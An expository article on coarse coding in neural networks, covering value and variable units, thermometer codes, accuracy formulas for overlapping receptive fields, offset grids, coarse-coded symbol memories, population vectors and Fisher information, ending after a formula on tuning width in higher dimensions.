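# Coarse Coding of Continuous Quantities: Discrete Detectors and Continuous Variables in Neural Networks

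## Two descriptions of a network that carries a quantity

Coarse coding represents a quantity, such as a position or an angle, by the joint activity of many units, each of which responds to a broad range of values. The idea comes from connectionism, the study of networks of simple, neuron-like units that excite or inhibit one another through connections of adjustable strength. Its best-known statement is in *Distributed Representations*, a 1986 chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart. Their central result, which they called surprising, is that a network with a limited number of units can record a quantity more accurately when each unit responds to a broad range of values.

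A network that uses coarse coding contains many imprecise detectors and also carries a fairly precise value. These may be two descriptions of the same fact or competing accounts of what the network represents. The difference matters to anyone trying to list a network's contents.

A hypothetical layer has six on/off units that respond to edges in an image. Their preferred orientations are 0°, 30°, 60°, 90°, 120° and 150°, and each unit turns on when an edge is within 40° of its preferred orientation. Orientations wrap around at 180°, where an edge looks the same as at 0°. An edge tilted at 30° turns on only the first three units.

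Listing which three of the layer's six detectors are active describes its present state completely. This is a property description, which presents the network as a set of discrete detectors, each for one property or range of values. The layer can also be described as holding a single quantity, orientation, whose value is now between 20° and 40°, since only an edge in that range activates exactly those three units. This is a variable description. It specifies the orientation more precisely than any single unit could, because each unit covers 80°.

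In this vocabulary, a detector is a unit (or something an analyst extracts from many units) that responds to a limited range of inputs, called its receptive field. A plot of the detector's activity against the value of the quantity is its tuning curve. The imaginary units have flat-topped blocks for tuning curves, while the curves of most real detectors have sloping sides. Walters (1987), in *Properties of Connectionist Variable Representations*, plotted tuning curves for a set of edge operators, which are small templates that a vision program compares with each patch of an image. The curves overlapped, as the six blocks do. She also found that an operator's response changed with the strength of the edge as well as its tilt, so a faint edge at the preferred angle and a strong edge at another angle can produce the same response. A tuning curve for orientation therefore shows only how a detector's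 response varies with tilt when everything else is held fixed.

Hinton and colleagues call a representation local when the network devotes one unit to each thing it represents. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many things. Their standard example is a dot on a plane. A local scheme divides the plane into small, non-overlapping zones and gives each zone a unit, so a dot turns on one unit. A coarse code is a distributed representation in which the zones are large, overlapping circles and the dot turns on every unit whose circle contains it.

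Williams (1984), in *On Self-Organization in Connectionist Networks*, treats the activity of a layer as a vector with one coordinate per unit. Each activity pattern is then a point in the layer's activation space, the space of all such vectors. For the six edge detectors, this space has six dimensions, and the pattern for the 30° edge is the point (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0).

### Value units, variable units and thermometers

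Connectionists of the 1980s treated the two descriptions as a choice between two kinds of unit. Dana Ballard, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, named the two kinds. He set out the distinction in a 1981 paper on computer vision. In *Cortical connections and parallel processing* (1986), he proposed that an important part of the cerebral cortex works with value units, which give the brain access to many values of a parameter at once.

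Ballard's *Parameter Networks* describes a value unit as standing permanently for one value, such as an edge at position (10, 10) with an orientation of 30° and a length of 5. The unit's output is a confidence between zero and one that such an edge is present, and it can rise if nearby edges of the same orientation line up with that edge. Because each unit's value is fixed, a network of value units in effect contains only constants. A variable unit's output is the value itself, and the unit has no separate way to signal confidence. Sejnowski's *Computation in Cerebral Cortex* (1987) interprets single neurons in sensory cortex as similar to value units, with the firing rate representing the probability that a variable lies in some region of the space of features.

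Walters compared variable units and value units by the memory they need. If a quantity can take *k* values, a single variable unit must be able to signal *k* different levels, which takes log₂ *k* bits. A value unit needs only one bit, but the network needs *k* such units. For eight values, the network needs either one three-bit unit or eight one-bit units. The variable unit uses fewer bits in total, but this advantage depends on how finely a unit can grade its activity. Hinton and colleagues warned against giving activity levels unlimited precision, since a single unit could then hold an infinite amount of information. Walters also allowed for intermediate units, with more than one bit and fewer than log₂ *k*, and noted that both biological and machine systems often use them.

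The thermometer code is a third option. It has a row of on/off units, and more of them switch on as the value grows, like mercury climbing past the marks on a glass tube. Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1995), in *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets*, describe networks that learned to sort lines of eight different lengths into a shorter and a longer half. Some of the networks received the lengths in thermometer code. Others received them in what the paper calls a place code, which is a row of value units. Here is the number 4, on a scale of 1 to 8, in those two codes and in a single variable unit whose activity runs from 0 to 1:

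| Encoding | Activity for the number 4 | How to recover the number |
|---|---|---|
| Value units | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | Position of the active unit |
| Thermometer | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | Count of the active units |
| Variable unit | 0.5 | Activity multiplied by 8 |

The right-hand column lists readouts. A readout is any procedure that recovers a value from a population's activity, whether the network or an analyst carries it out.

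The distances between the eight numbers in activation space depend on the code. With value units, any two numbers lie √2 apart, so 4 is as far from 5 as it is from 8. In thermometer code, the distance is the square root of the difference, so 4 lies 1 away from 5 and 2 away from 8. With a variable unit, the distance is proportional to the difference. Harnad and colleagues therefore treat the place code as the more arbitrary of their two codes and the thermometer code as closer to the structure of real lines.

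They also tried coarse versions, in which activity spills over to neighbouring units. The number 4 in coarse place code is 0, .001, .1, .99, .1, .001, 0, 0. Now 4 and 5 are about 1.27 apart, while 4 and 7 are still about 1.41 apart, so the code captures which numbers are close neighbours but very little else. On Ballard's reading, the .1 on the third unit is a weak confidence that the number is 3. It could equally be the tail of a broad tuning curve, which helps fix the number at 4 without indicating 3 in particular.

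Value units can also represent two numbers at once. For example, 4 and 7 together are 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 0. In a thermometer code, every unit that is active for 4 is also active for 7, so the 4 can't be detected. A variable unit can hold only one number. Walters points out that a variable code needs a separate copy of itself for each value it must hold at the same time.

The distinction was still in use in the 2000s. In *Reducing connectivity by using cortical modular bands*, Vitay, Rougier and Alexandre (2004) match Ballard's two schemes to two response shapes common in artificial networks: variable units to a sigmoid, which keeps rising as its input grows, and value units to a bell curve, which rises and then falls. They add that neuroscientists have observed the sigmoid in the peripheral nervous system and the bell curve in areas of the cortex.

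Coarse coding seems to belong with value units, and Walters classifies it as a code of value units whose responses overlap. But that label describes the units individually, and the classification is less clear for the group as a whole. Ballard had claimed that most single-cell recordings rule out variable units in the cortex. Barnden (1986), in *Connectionist value units*, a commentary in the same journal issue, objected that this follows only if a variable unit must be a single neuron. It could instead be a set of neurons, with different patterns across the set representing different values. Barnden did not assume that the members of such a set would themselves be value units, but his definition allows it. The six edge detectors would then be six value units that together form one variable unit.

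Williams gives a case in which one can check the translation by hand. In a row of ten units, the only patterns that ever occur have two adjacent units on and the rest off, which makes nine possible patterns. They vary along a single dimension, the position of the active pair, but this is hard to see in activation space because the ten-dimensional vector changes abruptly from one pattern to the next. A single variable unit can represent the same nine patterns if its activity rises with the pair's distance from the left end, and either code can be translated into the other without loss. Even so, Williams thought the two codes were far from interchangeable. He argued that a network could easily organise itself to map from variable units to another code, but that it would need learning mechanisms nobody had yet found to do the same from a code like the row of ten, if it could do so at all.

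### Features that are not single units

Researchers who study trained networks, especially large language models, often look for detectors among directions in activation space rather than single units. A single unit often responds to several kinds of input that have nothing obvious in common, so labelling the units one by one gives a poor inventory of detectors. This is unsurprising in a distributed representation, where each unit takes part in representing many things. If a layer of two units has the activity (3, 4), that point lies a distance of 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and this direction may correspond to something recognisable in the input even when neither unit does.

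The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller-scale network that an analyst trains on recorded activity from the first. It takes an activity vector **x**, computes a long list of strengths *f*₁, *f*₂, …, *f*ₘ, and tries to rebuild the vector as

**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₘ**d**ₘ,

where **b** is a fixed offset and each **d** is a direction that the autoencoder learns. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and also pushes most of the strengths to zero, so that a few directions at a time have to do the work. The list of directions is the dictionary, usually with many more entries than the layer has units, and each direction is a dictionary feature. Its strength plays the part that activity plays for a unit, which means that a dictionary feature can have a receptive field and a tuning curve too.

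Williams noted the possible mismatch between units and features in 1984, before the tool existed. One of the networks he described learned to pick out the principal components of its inputs, the directions along which they varied most. He pointed out that its individual units would not necessarily detect individual components, because the code could be spread across the units.

The word "feature" has changed meaning. Hinton and colleagues used it for an item in the input, such as a dot or an edge, that had a type and some continuous parameters, including orientation. Today it usually refers to something inside the network. An analyst can therefore list one feature for edges near 30° and another for edges near 60°, where Hinton and colleagues would have described two values of one parameter.

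### The question

Ballard's choice was about how a network or a brain is built. Here, a single network is already built and its activities are not in dispute. The question is whether the property description and the variable description describe the same facts about it at two levels, like a list of the lit segments on a digital clock and the time it shows. The alternative is that they differ about what the network represents, so that one can be right and the other wrong.

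Anyone with a table of the six receptive fields can work out that the edge lies between 20° and 40°, but this does not show whether the rest of the network uses an orientation or only six separate signals. Sullins (1985), in *Value Cell Encoding Strategies*, an early analysis of coarse coding, says that arrays of coarse cells behave "as if fine points were represented", even though no cell stands for any fine point. One can read the "as if" as a cautious claim that the layer represents these points or as a warning that it does not.

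There are three views of how the two descriptions relate. The first is that both are true, because the detectors' activities together amount to the value. The second is that the detectors are the real features and the variable is an analyst's summary of them. The third is that the network represents a continuous variable, and the separate detectors are only the pieces into which the network's units, or the analyst's method, happen to divide it.

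## How overlapping on/off detectors locate a value

Hinton and colleagues explain the precision of a coarse code geometrically, using a single dot on a plane and units that are either on or off. They define a code's accuracy as the number of different encodings (patterns of on and off units) that occur as the dot moves a standard distance. In the calculations below, the plane is a square with sides of length 1, the standard distance is also 1, and the network has 100 units.

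The simplest scheme splits the units into an X group and a Y group of 50 each. Each X unit covers a vertical strip of the square and each Y unit covers a horizontal strip, so a dot turns on one unit in each group. Moving the dot from left to right produces 50 encodings, and doubling the number of units doubles the number of encodings.

The scheme fails when there are two dots. If they are at diagonally opposite corners of a rectangle, they turn on two X units and two Y units, but dots at the other two corners would turn on the same four units. The pattern gives both x values and both y values but not which x goes with which y. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem.

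It also causes trouble when there is only one dot. Suppose a later unit should respond to a dot at (x₁, y₁) or (x₂, y₂), but not at (x₁, y₂) or (x₂, y₁). The unit adds up its weighted inputs and turns on when the total passes a threshold. The weights from x₁ and y₁ must together pass the threshold, and so must the weights from x₂ and y₂, so all four add up to more than twice the threshold. The dots at (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁) use the same four weights, two each, so at least one of these dots must also turn the unit on.

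Both problems go away if each unit stands for a combination of x and y. In the local version, 100 small zones form a 10 by 10 grid. Accuracy drops to 10, because a path from one side to the other passes through only 10 zones. In *k* dimensions, the accuracy of *n* such zones is proportional to the *k*th root of *n*. Doubling the accuracy takes four times as many units in a plane and 64 times as many in six dimensions.

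The local code is wasteful because its units are nearly always off. A unit that is on half the time conveys one bit of information. With one dot in the square, each of the 100 units is on 1% of the time and conveys about 0.08 bits. Larger zones would contain the dot more often, but 100 of them fit in the square only if they overlap.

### Counting the boundaries

Each unit now has a circular zone of radius *r*, with the centres scattered at random over the square. A unit turns on or off only when the dot crosses the edge of its circle, so the encoding changes only at these edges. Counting the edges that lie across the dot's path gives the accuracy.

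A straight path cuts through a circle if the circle's centre lies within *r* of the path. Those centres occupy a strip of length 1 and width 2*r*, so the path cuts through about 2*nr* circles. It crosses the edge of each circle twice, on the way in and on the way out, which makes about 4*nr* encodings. With 100 circles of radius 0.1, the path cuts through about 20 circles and produces about 40 encodings. Doubling the radius to 0.2 doubles both numbers. These figures ignore the effect of circles that stick out past the edges of the square.

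| How 100 units divide the square | Units on for one dot | Encodings along one side |
|---|---|---|
| X group and Y group | 2 | 50 |
| Small zones, no overlap | 1 | 10 |
| Circles of radius 0.1 | about 3 | about 40 |
| Circles of radius 0.2 | about 13 | about 80 |

A circle of radius 0.2 covers an eighth of the square, so a single unit with that zone narrows down the dot's position very little. The whole set locates the dot to about an eightieth of a side. For a single dot, the X and Y groups still do better than circles of radius 0.1. The circles' advantage is that each one ties a range of x to a range of y, so two dots far apart turn on separate clusters of units.

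The count assumes that every crossing produces a new encoding. But a dot that enters a circle and leaves it without crossing any other edge returns to its old encoding. Hinton and colleagues treat this as negligible when many circles contain each point. At radius 0.1 it is already uncommon, since the dot crosses an edge every 0.025 on average and travels about 0.16 inside a typical circle.

The same argument works in *k* dimensions. The strip around the path becomes a cylinder of fixed length, and its cross-section has *k* − 1 dimensions and radius *r*. The number of centres inside it is therefore proportional to *r* raised to the power *k* − 1, which gives the chapter's main formula:

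accuracy ∝ *n r*^(*k*−1)

The paper's example is a short edge in three-dimensional space that stops at a definite point. Its position and orientation take six numbers, so *k* is 6, and doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵, or 32. This holds only if the zones already cover the space many times over, which takes many units in six dimensions. A six-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 needs about 1.9 million zones of radius 0.1 for the average point to lie in ten of them. At radius 0.2, it needs about 30,000.

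In one dimension the exponent is zero, so the radius drops out of the formula. Each detector covers an interval, and a path along the line crosses both ends however far apart they are. For example, the twelve ends of the six edge detectors from the opening example divide the range of orientations at 10°, 20°, 40°, 50°, 70° and so on. If the detectors responded within 20° of their preferred orientations instead of 40°, the ends would fall at the same twelve places. The six detectors do better than six blocks laid end to end, which would share their boundaries and give only six encodings. Once the blocks overlap enough to separate those boundaries, making them wider adds no encodings.

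Hinton's *Shape Representation in Parallel Systems* had reached the same result by another route in 1981. He asked how likely two points a short distance *s* apart are to receive different encodings, which happens when at least one zone contains only one of them. If the zones have radius *r*, the centres of such zones lie inside a circle of radius *r* around one point but outside the same circle around the other. This leaves two thin crescents, each with an area of about 2*rs* when *s* is much smaller than *r*. With 100 zones and points 0.01 apart, increasing *r* from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the average number of centres in the crescents from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of different encodings from about 33% to about 55%.

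Hinton concluded that the number of units needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/*r*^(*k*−1). He admitted that the argument was hard to turn into a formal proof, because the amount by which *r* must exceed *s* depends on the number of dimensions.

Hinton, in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, points out that each on/off unit draws a boundary between the points that activate it and the points that don't. Dividing a space into many small regions takes a lot of boundary, and larger zones have more of it. Doubling the radius of the 100 circles from 0.1 to 0.2 increases their total circumference from about 63 to about 126. On a line, every interval has two boundary points, so making it longer adds no boundary.

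By a similar count, 100 random circles of radius 0.2 cut the square into roughly 5,000 small regions, and the dot can move within any one region without changing the state of any unit. On/off units can therefore locate a value only to finite precision, however many there are, although the variable they are said to carry is continuous. Graded units do not have this limit, but noise limits their precision.

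Units in the visual cortex that respond to complex features often have large receptive fields. Based on their analysis, Hinton and colleagues suggested that these large fields might serve to pinpoint where a feature is, whereas neuroscientists tended to see them as a step towards recognising the feature wherever it appears. Eurich and Schwegler (1997), in *Coarse coding*, later calculated how well a population of neurons can locate things as a function of receptive field size, and also found that particularly large fields do well. They call this quantity resolution, but they are explaining precise localisation, which is closer to what Hinton and colleagues mean by accuracy. These results don't establish that large fields evolved to locate features, but they remove one reason for thinking that neurons with large fields must be bad at it.

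### Sullins's offset grids

Random circles make the averages easy to calculate but leave to chance which points get different encodings. Sullins analysed a regular arrangement that guarantees every point its own encoding. Suppose each of *k* dimensions has *N* values to distinguish. A local code needs one cell for each combination, or *N*^*k* cells. Sullins replaces this fine grid with *D* coarse grids whose cells are *D* values wide, each grid shifted diagonally by one value from the last. Each coarse grid has (*N*/*D*)^*k* cells, so the *D* grids have *N*^*k*/*D*^(*k*−1) cells in total.

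With *N* = 100 and *D* = 10, and ignoring a few extra cells at the edges, the numbers are:

| Dimensions | Cells in the fine grid | Cells in ten coarse grids | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 times |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 times |

At a fixed accuracy, the saving in cells also has the exponent *k* − 1. In two dimensions, a single ordinary grid with the same 1,000 cells would distinguish only about 32 values along each side instead of 100.

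For example, three offset grids with cells three values wide can locate a point at x = 4 and y = 7 in two dimensions. In the first grid, the active cell covers x from 3 to 5 and y from 6 to 8. In the second, it covers x from 2 to 4 and y from 5 to 7. In the third, it covers x from 4 to 6 and y from 7 to 9. Counting how many active cells cover each fine position recovers the point, because only (4, 7) lies in all three. The lecture uses the same arrangement and explains that it saves cells overall because using three grids multiplies the number of cells by three, while the larger cells divide it by nine.

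The savings grow with the number of dimensions. In 1981 Hinton considered three-dimensional visual features, whose position, orientation and size vary along seven dimensions in total. At 100 values per dimension, a local code needs 10¹⁴ units for each type of feature. Ten offset grids with cells ten values wide would need 10⁸, a million times fewer. Hinton argued that such savings made it harder to dismiss a model of vision merely because it seemed to need too many units.

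### What the accuracy costs

So far, only one item has been present at a time. Accuracy is how finely a code locates that item. Resolution is the ability to distinguish several items present at once, and large receptive fields reduce it.

Even in one dimension, overlapping detectors can signal values that are not present. With three offset grids and cells three values wide, the value 2 turns on the cells for 0–2, 2–4 and 1–3, and the value 5 turns on the cells for 3–5, 5–7 and 4–6. When both are present, all six cells are on. These include the three cells for the value 3, which are 3–5, 2–4 and 1–3, and all three cells for the value 4. Since 3 and 4 each have as many active cells as 2 and 5, no readout can tell from these cells whether 3 and 4 are present. Sullins treats this false signalling, also called the illusory conjunction problem, as the main danger of too much overlap.

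Hinton and colleagues mention a partial remedy in which each unit counts the items in its field instead of just turning on. In the example, every active cell would then have a count of 1. If 3 and 4 were also present, the cell for 3–5 would have a count of 3. This works for a few nearby items but not for many.

Sullins ran simulations to find out how many points a set of grids can hold. He varied the number of values per dimension from 4 to 128 and the number of dimensions from 2 to 8. For each setting he made 50 runs and kept doubling the number of random points until at least five runs produced an error. With 128 values per dimension and cells 11 values wide, this took 4 points in two dimensions, 32 in four and 2,048 in eight. With cells 64 values wide, it took 2 points in two dimensions and 8 in eight.

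These figures are rough, partly because of the doubling and partly because of how Sullins counted errors. The computer did not have enough memory to rebuild the fine grid, so he counted an error whenever two points shared any coarse cell. This rule misses some false signals and counts errors where there are none. In the example above, it would miss the two absent values signalled by 2 and 5, which share no cells, and would count an error for 2 and 3, which share two cells but signal nothing false. The trends are more reliable than the individual numbers. Wider cells allow fewer points, and extra dimensions leave more room to spread points out.

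Sullins also compared coarse coding with a scheme that keeps a fine row of cells for each dimension, like the X and Y groups, and adds one coarse grid to record roughly which values go together. For two dimensions, with *N* = 100 and *D* = 10, this takes 200 fine cells and 100 coarse ones. By his calculation, the mixed scheme could hold slightly more points than the offset grids, and about four times as many at the extreme of the range he tested. He inferred that the loss of information probably depends much more on how far one shrinks the representation than on how one does it. The comparison may favor coarse coding, because it holds the cell width fixed, which usually leaves the mixed scheme with fewer cells. So coarse coding is only one of the efficient ways to store a few accurate values at once.

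As a rule of thumb, Hinton and colleagues suggest making the receptive fields roughly as wide as the typical distance between items that are present at the same time. Circles of radius 0.2 suit dots about 0.4 apart, and only a handful of dots fit in the square at that spacing. If items are so dense that a local code would keep its units on about half the time, coarse coding can only make matters worse, since there is no idle capacity to exploit. Some tasks, however, lose little accuracy under coarse coding. Sullins mentions a system for recognising two-dimensional images that used the Hough transform, a method in which scattered pieces of evidence vote for the shape that would explain them. The system set *D* to the square root of *N* and reduced the space needed by a factor of √*N* without significant loss of accuracy.

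The other major limit is on how the rest of the network can use the code. Suppose again that each active unit has a fixed effect on a later unit and that the effects add up. When a dot among the circles of radius 0.2 moves by 0.01, it crosses 0.8 edges on average, while about 13 units are on. Most of the active units stay the same, so the total effect can hardly change unless a unit that switches on or off has a very large weight. That weight would then affect the total across the unit's whole circle, which covers an eighth of the square. Hinton and colleagues conclude that, broadly speaking, coarse coding is useful only if the effect required of each value is the average of those required of its neighbours.

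Ten offset grids in two dimensions have 1,000 cells, and therefore 1,000 weights to a later unit, but they distinguish 10,000 positions, so the weights cannot set the response to every position independently. In one dimension, offset grids don't reduce the number of cells needed, so there are as many weights as positions.

One could get around the restriction by first translating the coarse code into finely tuned units, one for each position, and connecting those to the later unit. But the network would then need all the units that coarse coding was supposed to save, so Hinton and colleagues see no point in using the code in that case. They expect the averaging condition to hold for nearly all spatial tasks at a fine enough scale, and the scale at which it fails limits how large the receptive fields can be. They also noticed that in many visual illusions, lines and shapes influence one another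 over distances much greater than people's uncertainty about where the lines and shapes are. Large, overlapping fields would produce both the precise location and the long-range interference.

Another drawback is that coarse-coded representations tend to become coarser when they interact. The authors thought that the units within each representation would probably have to inhibit one another to prevent this, but they left the problem for later research.

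### Symbols with no order

Hinton and colleagues extend coarse coding from continuous quantities to any collection of items by letting a unit's receptive field be a set of items. The active units together identify the item that belongs to all their sets, just as overlapping circles identify a position. Hinton and colleagues still wanted the sets to be meaningful, so that membership in one set would imply something about membership in others and the connections between units could express those regularities.

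Rosenfeld and Touretzky (1988), in *Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories and Their Properties*, studied memories without that requirement. Each symbol's pattern can be any subset of the units. Storing a symbol turns on every unit in its pattern, and a symbol counts as present if all those units are on. As the memory fills up, the stored symbols may together turn on every unit in the pattern of a symbol that was never stored, which Rosenfeld and Touretzky call a ghost. This is the same failure as the false 3 and 4 in the offset grids, and there is no general way to tell a ghost from a stored symbol by inspecting the memory.

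Their simplest scheme puts each unit into each symbol's pattern at random, with probability *s*. After *m* symbols have gone into the memory, a given unit is still off with probability (1 − *s*)^*m*. A unit can expose the absence of some other symbol only if it belongs to that symbol's pattern and is off, which has probability *s*(1 − *s*)^*m*. The symbol becomes a ghost if none of the *N* units exposes it, so the probability of that is

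[1 − *s*(1 − *s*)^*m*]^*N*

The best compromise is *s* = 1/(*m* + 1), because small patterns easily become ghosts and large patterns easily create them. For a fixed set of symbols and a fixed risk of ghosts, the number of symbols the memory can hold then grows in proportion to the number of units.

Rosenfeld and Touretzky checked the formula against DCPS, a working system that Touretzky and Hinton had built to apply if-then rules using neuron-like units. Its memory stores triples of letters from a 25-letter alphabet. A local code would need one unit for each of the 15,625 possible triples, but DCPS uses 2,000 units. Each unit has three randomly chosen sets of six letters, one for each place in the triple, and responds to the 216 triples that can be made from them. In 10,000 trials, the memory could hold 48 triples before the chance of a ghost reached 1%, compared with the 51 that the formula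 predicted.

The units of a memory for purely arbitrary symbols fit the description of coarse detectors, with large, overlapping receptive fields and precise joint patterns. It would still be odd to say that such a memory carries a variable, because the symbols have no neighbours. Rosenfeld and Touretzky, in *Scaling Properties of Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories*, stress that the units in a pattern have no relationship to the symbol's meaning, and that similar patterns for different symbols are generally undesirable. Neighbouring positions of the dot, however, share most of their units, so a small movement changes the pattern only slightly. Whether a variable description is justified therefore depends on how the receptive fields are arranged as well as on joint precision.

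Some codes lie between the two, such as the one in Rumelhart and McClelland's model, which learned the past tenses of English verbs. It represented words as triples of neighbouring speech sounds. Each of the model's 460 units responded to a combination of three phonetic features, such as a stop consonant followed by a long vowel and then a nasal, so triples that sounded alike shared units. Rosenfeld and Touretzky credit this overlap for the model's ability to handle new verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland blurred the receptive fields further to strengthen this effect, although the overlap somewhat reduced the model's storage capacity.

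## Graded responses, noise and the curve a population traces

The detectors described so far are either on or off. Neurons and the units of artificial networks usually respond by degrees, and a partial response roughly indicates how far the value is from the detector's preferred value, which allows a finer readout. But real responses are noisy, and noise changes how tuning width affects precision.

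Ballard took up graded responses in 1987 because a row of value units had no good way to represent numbers that fell between the units' fixed values. In the simplest version of his remedy, interpolation coding, an activity of 0.3 on the unit for 3 and 0.7 on the unit for 4 represents 3.7, the average of the units' values weighted by their activity (0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 4).

Ballard noted that his scheme extends across functional mappings and can combine different sources of evidence. The simple version already does both. In a network that squares numbers, the unit for 3 can pass its activity to a unit for 9, and the unit for 4 to a unit for 16. The same activities of 0.3 and 0.7 that represented 3.7 then represent 13.9, close to the correct 13.69. If a second source of evidence indicates that the original number is 3.5, it adds 0.5 to the activity of the units for 3 and 4. Their activities become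 0.8 and 1.2, and the weighted average is 3.6, midway between 3.5 and 3.7.

Ballard had earlier interpreted activity as confidence, so activities of 0.3 and 0.7 would have meant that the number was possibly 3 and probably 4. Which interpretation applies depends on how the activities are read out. Using them to take a weighted average of 3 and 4 means the two units together represent a single number, 3.7, whereas comparing them means treating the units as competing hypotheses.

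Saund (1986), in *Abstraction and Representation of Continuous Variables in Connectionist Networks*, spread each value over a row of units. His longer account, *Dimensionality-Reduction Using Connectionist Networks* (1987), calls such a row a scalar-set. Its activity forms a smooth bump centred on the value, and the readout slides a bump of the same shape along the row until the squared differences from the actual activities are as small as possible. Saund reported that eight units could represent a value to better than one part in 50. Eight on/off detectors, by contrast, can divide a line into at most seventeen stretches, because their ranges have sixteen ends in total.

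He chose a row of units over a single unit with variable activity because a unit has only one weight to each unit in the next layer. If its activity level represented the value, a larger value could only push the next unit further in the same direction. A row has a separate weight for each part of the range, so it can drive the next unit strongly for middle values and weakly for extreme ones.

Saund wanted a network to learn that a set of points in a plane all lay on a curve, and to describe each point by its position along that curve. The network received x and y as two scalar-sets and had to reproduce them after passing them through one scalar-set in the middle. Ordinary training could teach it to reproduce its input, but the middle units would not necessarily form a bump, because their code depended on the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Saund therefore added a second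 training signal that sharpened the tallest peak in the middle layer and flattened the rest, so that the layer came to hold a single value.

### Three units and one direction

Three units are enough to represent a direction in a plane exactly. Their preferred directions are 0°, 120° and 240°, and each unit's activity is 1 plus the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the actual one. Activity therefore falls smoothly from 2 at the preferred direction to 0 at 180° from it, so each unit is broadly tuned and responds to every direction except the opposite one.

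For a direction of 50°, the activities are:

| Preferred direction | Angle from 50° | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 50° | 1.64 |
| 120° | 70° | 1.34 |
| 240° | 170° | 0.02 |

No single unit's activity identifies the direction, because the first unit would also be at 1.64 for 310° and the second would also be at 1.34 for 190°. To combine the activities, one can draw an arrow for each unit, pointing in its preferred direction and as long as its activity, and add the arrows end to end. The resulting arrow is 1.5 long and points to exactly 50°.

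This works for every direction. Each activity includes a constant 1, and these constants contribute three equal arrows 120° apart, which cancel. The remaining cosines are the projections of the true direction onto the three preferred directions. Adding the preferred-direction arrows, each scaled by its cosine, gives the true direction at 1.5 times its original length. Doubling all three activities doubles the length of the final arrow but leaves its direction unchanged, so the decoded direction doesn't depend on the overall strength of the response.

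The sum of the arrows is the population vector. Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, applied it to recordings from monkeys that reached for lit buttons in eight directions in three-dimensional space. A cosine tuning curve fitted 224 of the 282 motor cortex neurons they studied. One example cell fired at about 17.4 impulses per second plus 17.3 times the cosine of the angle from its preferred direction, almost exactly the shape used above. They found no neurons that responded to only one or two neighbouring directions.

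They set the length of each cell's arrow to its firing rate minus its baseline rate, so the arrow of a cell firing below baseline pointed away from its preferred direction. The sum of the 224 arrows pointed close to the direction of the movement. Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets*, extended the analysis to 475 cells and concluded that the population "could determine uniquely" the direction of a reach. The researchers calculated these sums themselves, and the brain does not necessarily do the same.

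The population vector's accuracy also depends on how the detectors' preferred directions are arranged. If the three units prefer 0°, 90° and 240° instead, a direction of 50° gives a population vector at about 55°, even with no noise and with the baselines subtracted. The three activities still determine the direction exactly, so the error comes from how the population vector combines them. *Population coding in mouse visual cortex* reports a more serious case, in which the recorded neurons mostly responded to two opposite directions of motion, so their contributions largely cancelled. The population vector did better than chance but much worse than more complex readouts of the same activity.

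A cruder readout uses the preferred direction of the most active unit as its estimate. For the three units, this gives 0° for every direction between 300° and 60°, with an average error of 30°. This method treats the population as a set of value units, and its precision is limited by the spacing between their preferred directions.

### Maximum likelihood and the spike count

Because of noise, the same value produces different activities on different occasions. A maximum likelihood readout calculates how probable the observed activities would be given each candidate value, and selects the value that makes them most probable. Unlike the population vector, it requires every tuning curve and the noise distribution.

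A common model of neural noise is the Poisson distribution, in which the number of spikes (nerve impulses) varies from trial to trial with a variance equal to its mean. Suppose that each neuron has a Gaussian tuning curve, the familiar bell shape, with its peak at a preferred value *c* and a width (standard deviation) σ. If the preferred values cover the line densely and evenly, the expected total number of spikes is the same for every value. Each spike from a neuron that prefers *c* then multiplies the likelihood of a candidate value θ by

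exp(−(θ − *c*)² / 2σ²).

The product of these factors is largest when θ is the average of the neurons' preferred values, weighted by spike count. The maximum likelihood estimate is therefore the same weighted average used in the simple version of interpolation coding.

For directions, the corresponding bell shape is the von Mises curve, which resembles a Gaussian wrapped around a circle. *Biases in neural population codes with a few active neurons* notes that with dense von Mises tuning and Poisson noise, the population vector and maximum likelihood give identical estimates. Otherwise, population vector estimates generally vary more from trial to trial than maximum likelihood estimates do.

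### How tuning width affects precision

Fisher information measures how precisely noisy activity can fix a value. It is the average curvature of the logarithm of the likelihood at the true value:

*J*(θ) = −E[ d² log *p*(**r** | θ) / dθ² ],

where **r** is the set of activities, *p* is their probability, and E denotes an average over the noise. A sharply curved likelihood singles out a narrow range of values. No readout that is right on average can have a standard error below 1/√*J*.

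In the Gaussian case, the logarithm of each spike's factor is −(θ − *c*)²/2σ², whose second derivative is −1/σ². Every spike therefore adds 1/σ² to the Fisher information, whichever neuron it came from. If each neuron is expected to fire *A* spikes at its peak and there are ρ neurons per degree, the expected total is √(2π) ρ*A*σ spikes. Multiplying by 1/σ² gives

*J* = √(2π) ρ*A* / σ.

With one neuron per degree, 10 expected spikes at the peak and a width of 10°, the population fires about 251 spikes, and the smallest possible error is about 0.63°. With a width of 5°, it fires only about 125 spikes, but the error falls to about 0.45°. Each spike works like a separate measurement with an error equal to the width σ, so halving the width reduces the overall error more than losing half the spikes increases it.

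For a single quantity with this kind of noise, broader detectors make a population less precise, though people often take coarse coding to show the opposite. The precision comes from the number of detectors. Detectors with a width of 10° still locate a value to within 0.63°, about a sixteenth of their width, because so many of them respond. Using four neurons per degree would halve the error to 0.32°.

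The calculation also shows what changes in higher dimensions. Widening the tuning curves equally in all *k* dimensions increases the number of responding neurons, and so the number of spikes, in proportion to σ^*k*. Each spike still contributes 1/σ² about each dimension, which gives

*J* ∝ σ^(*k*−2).

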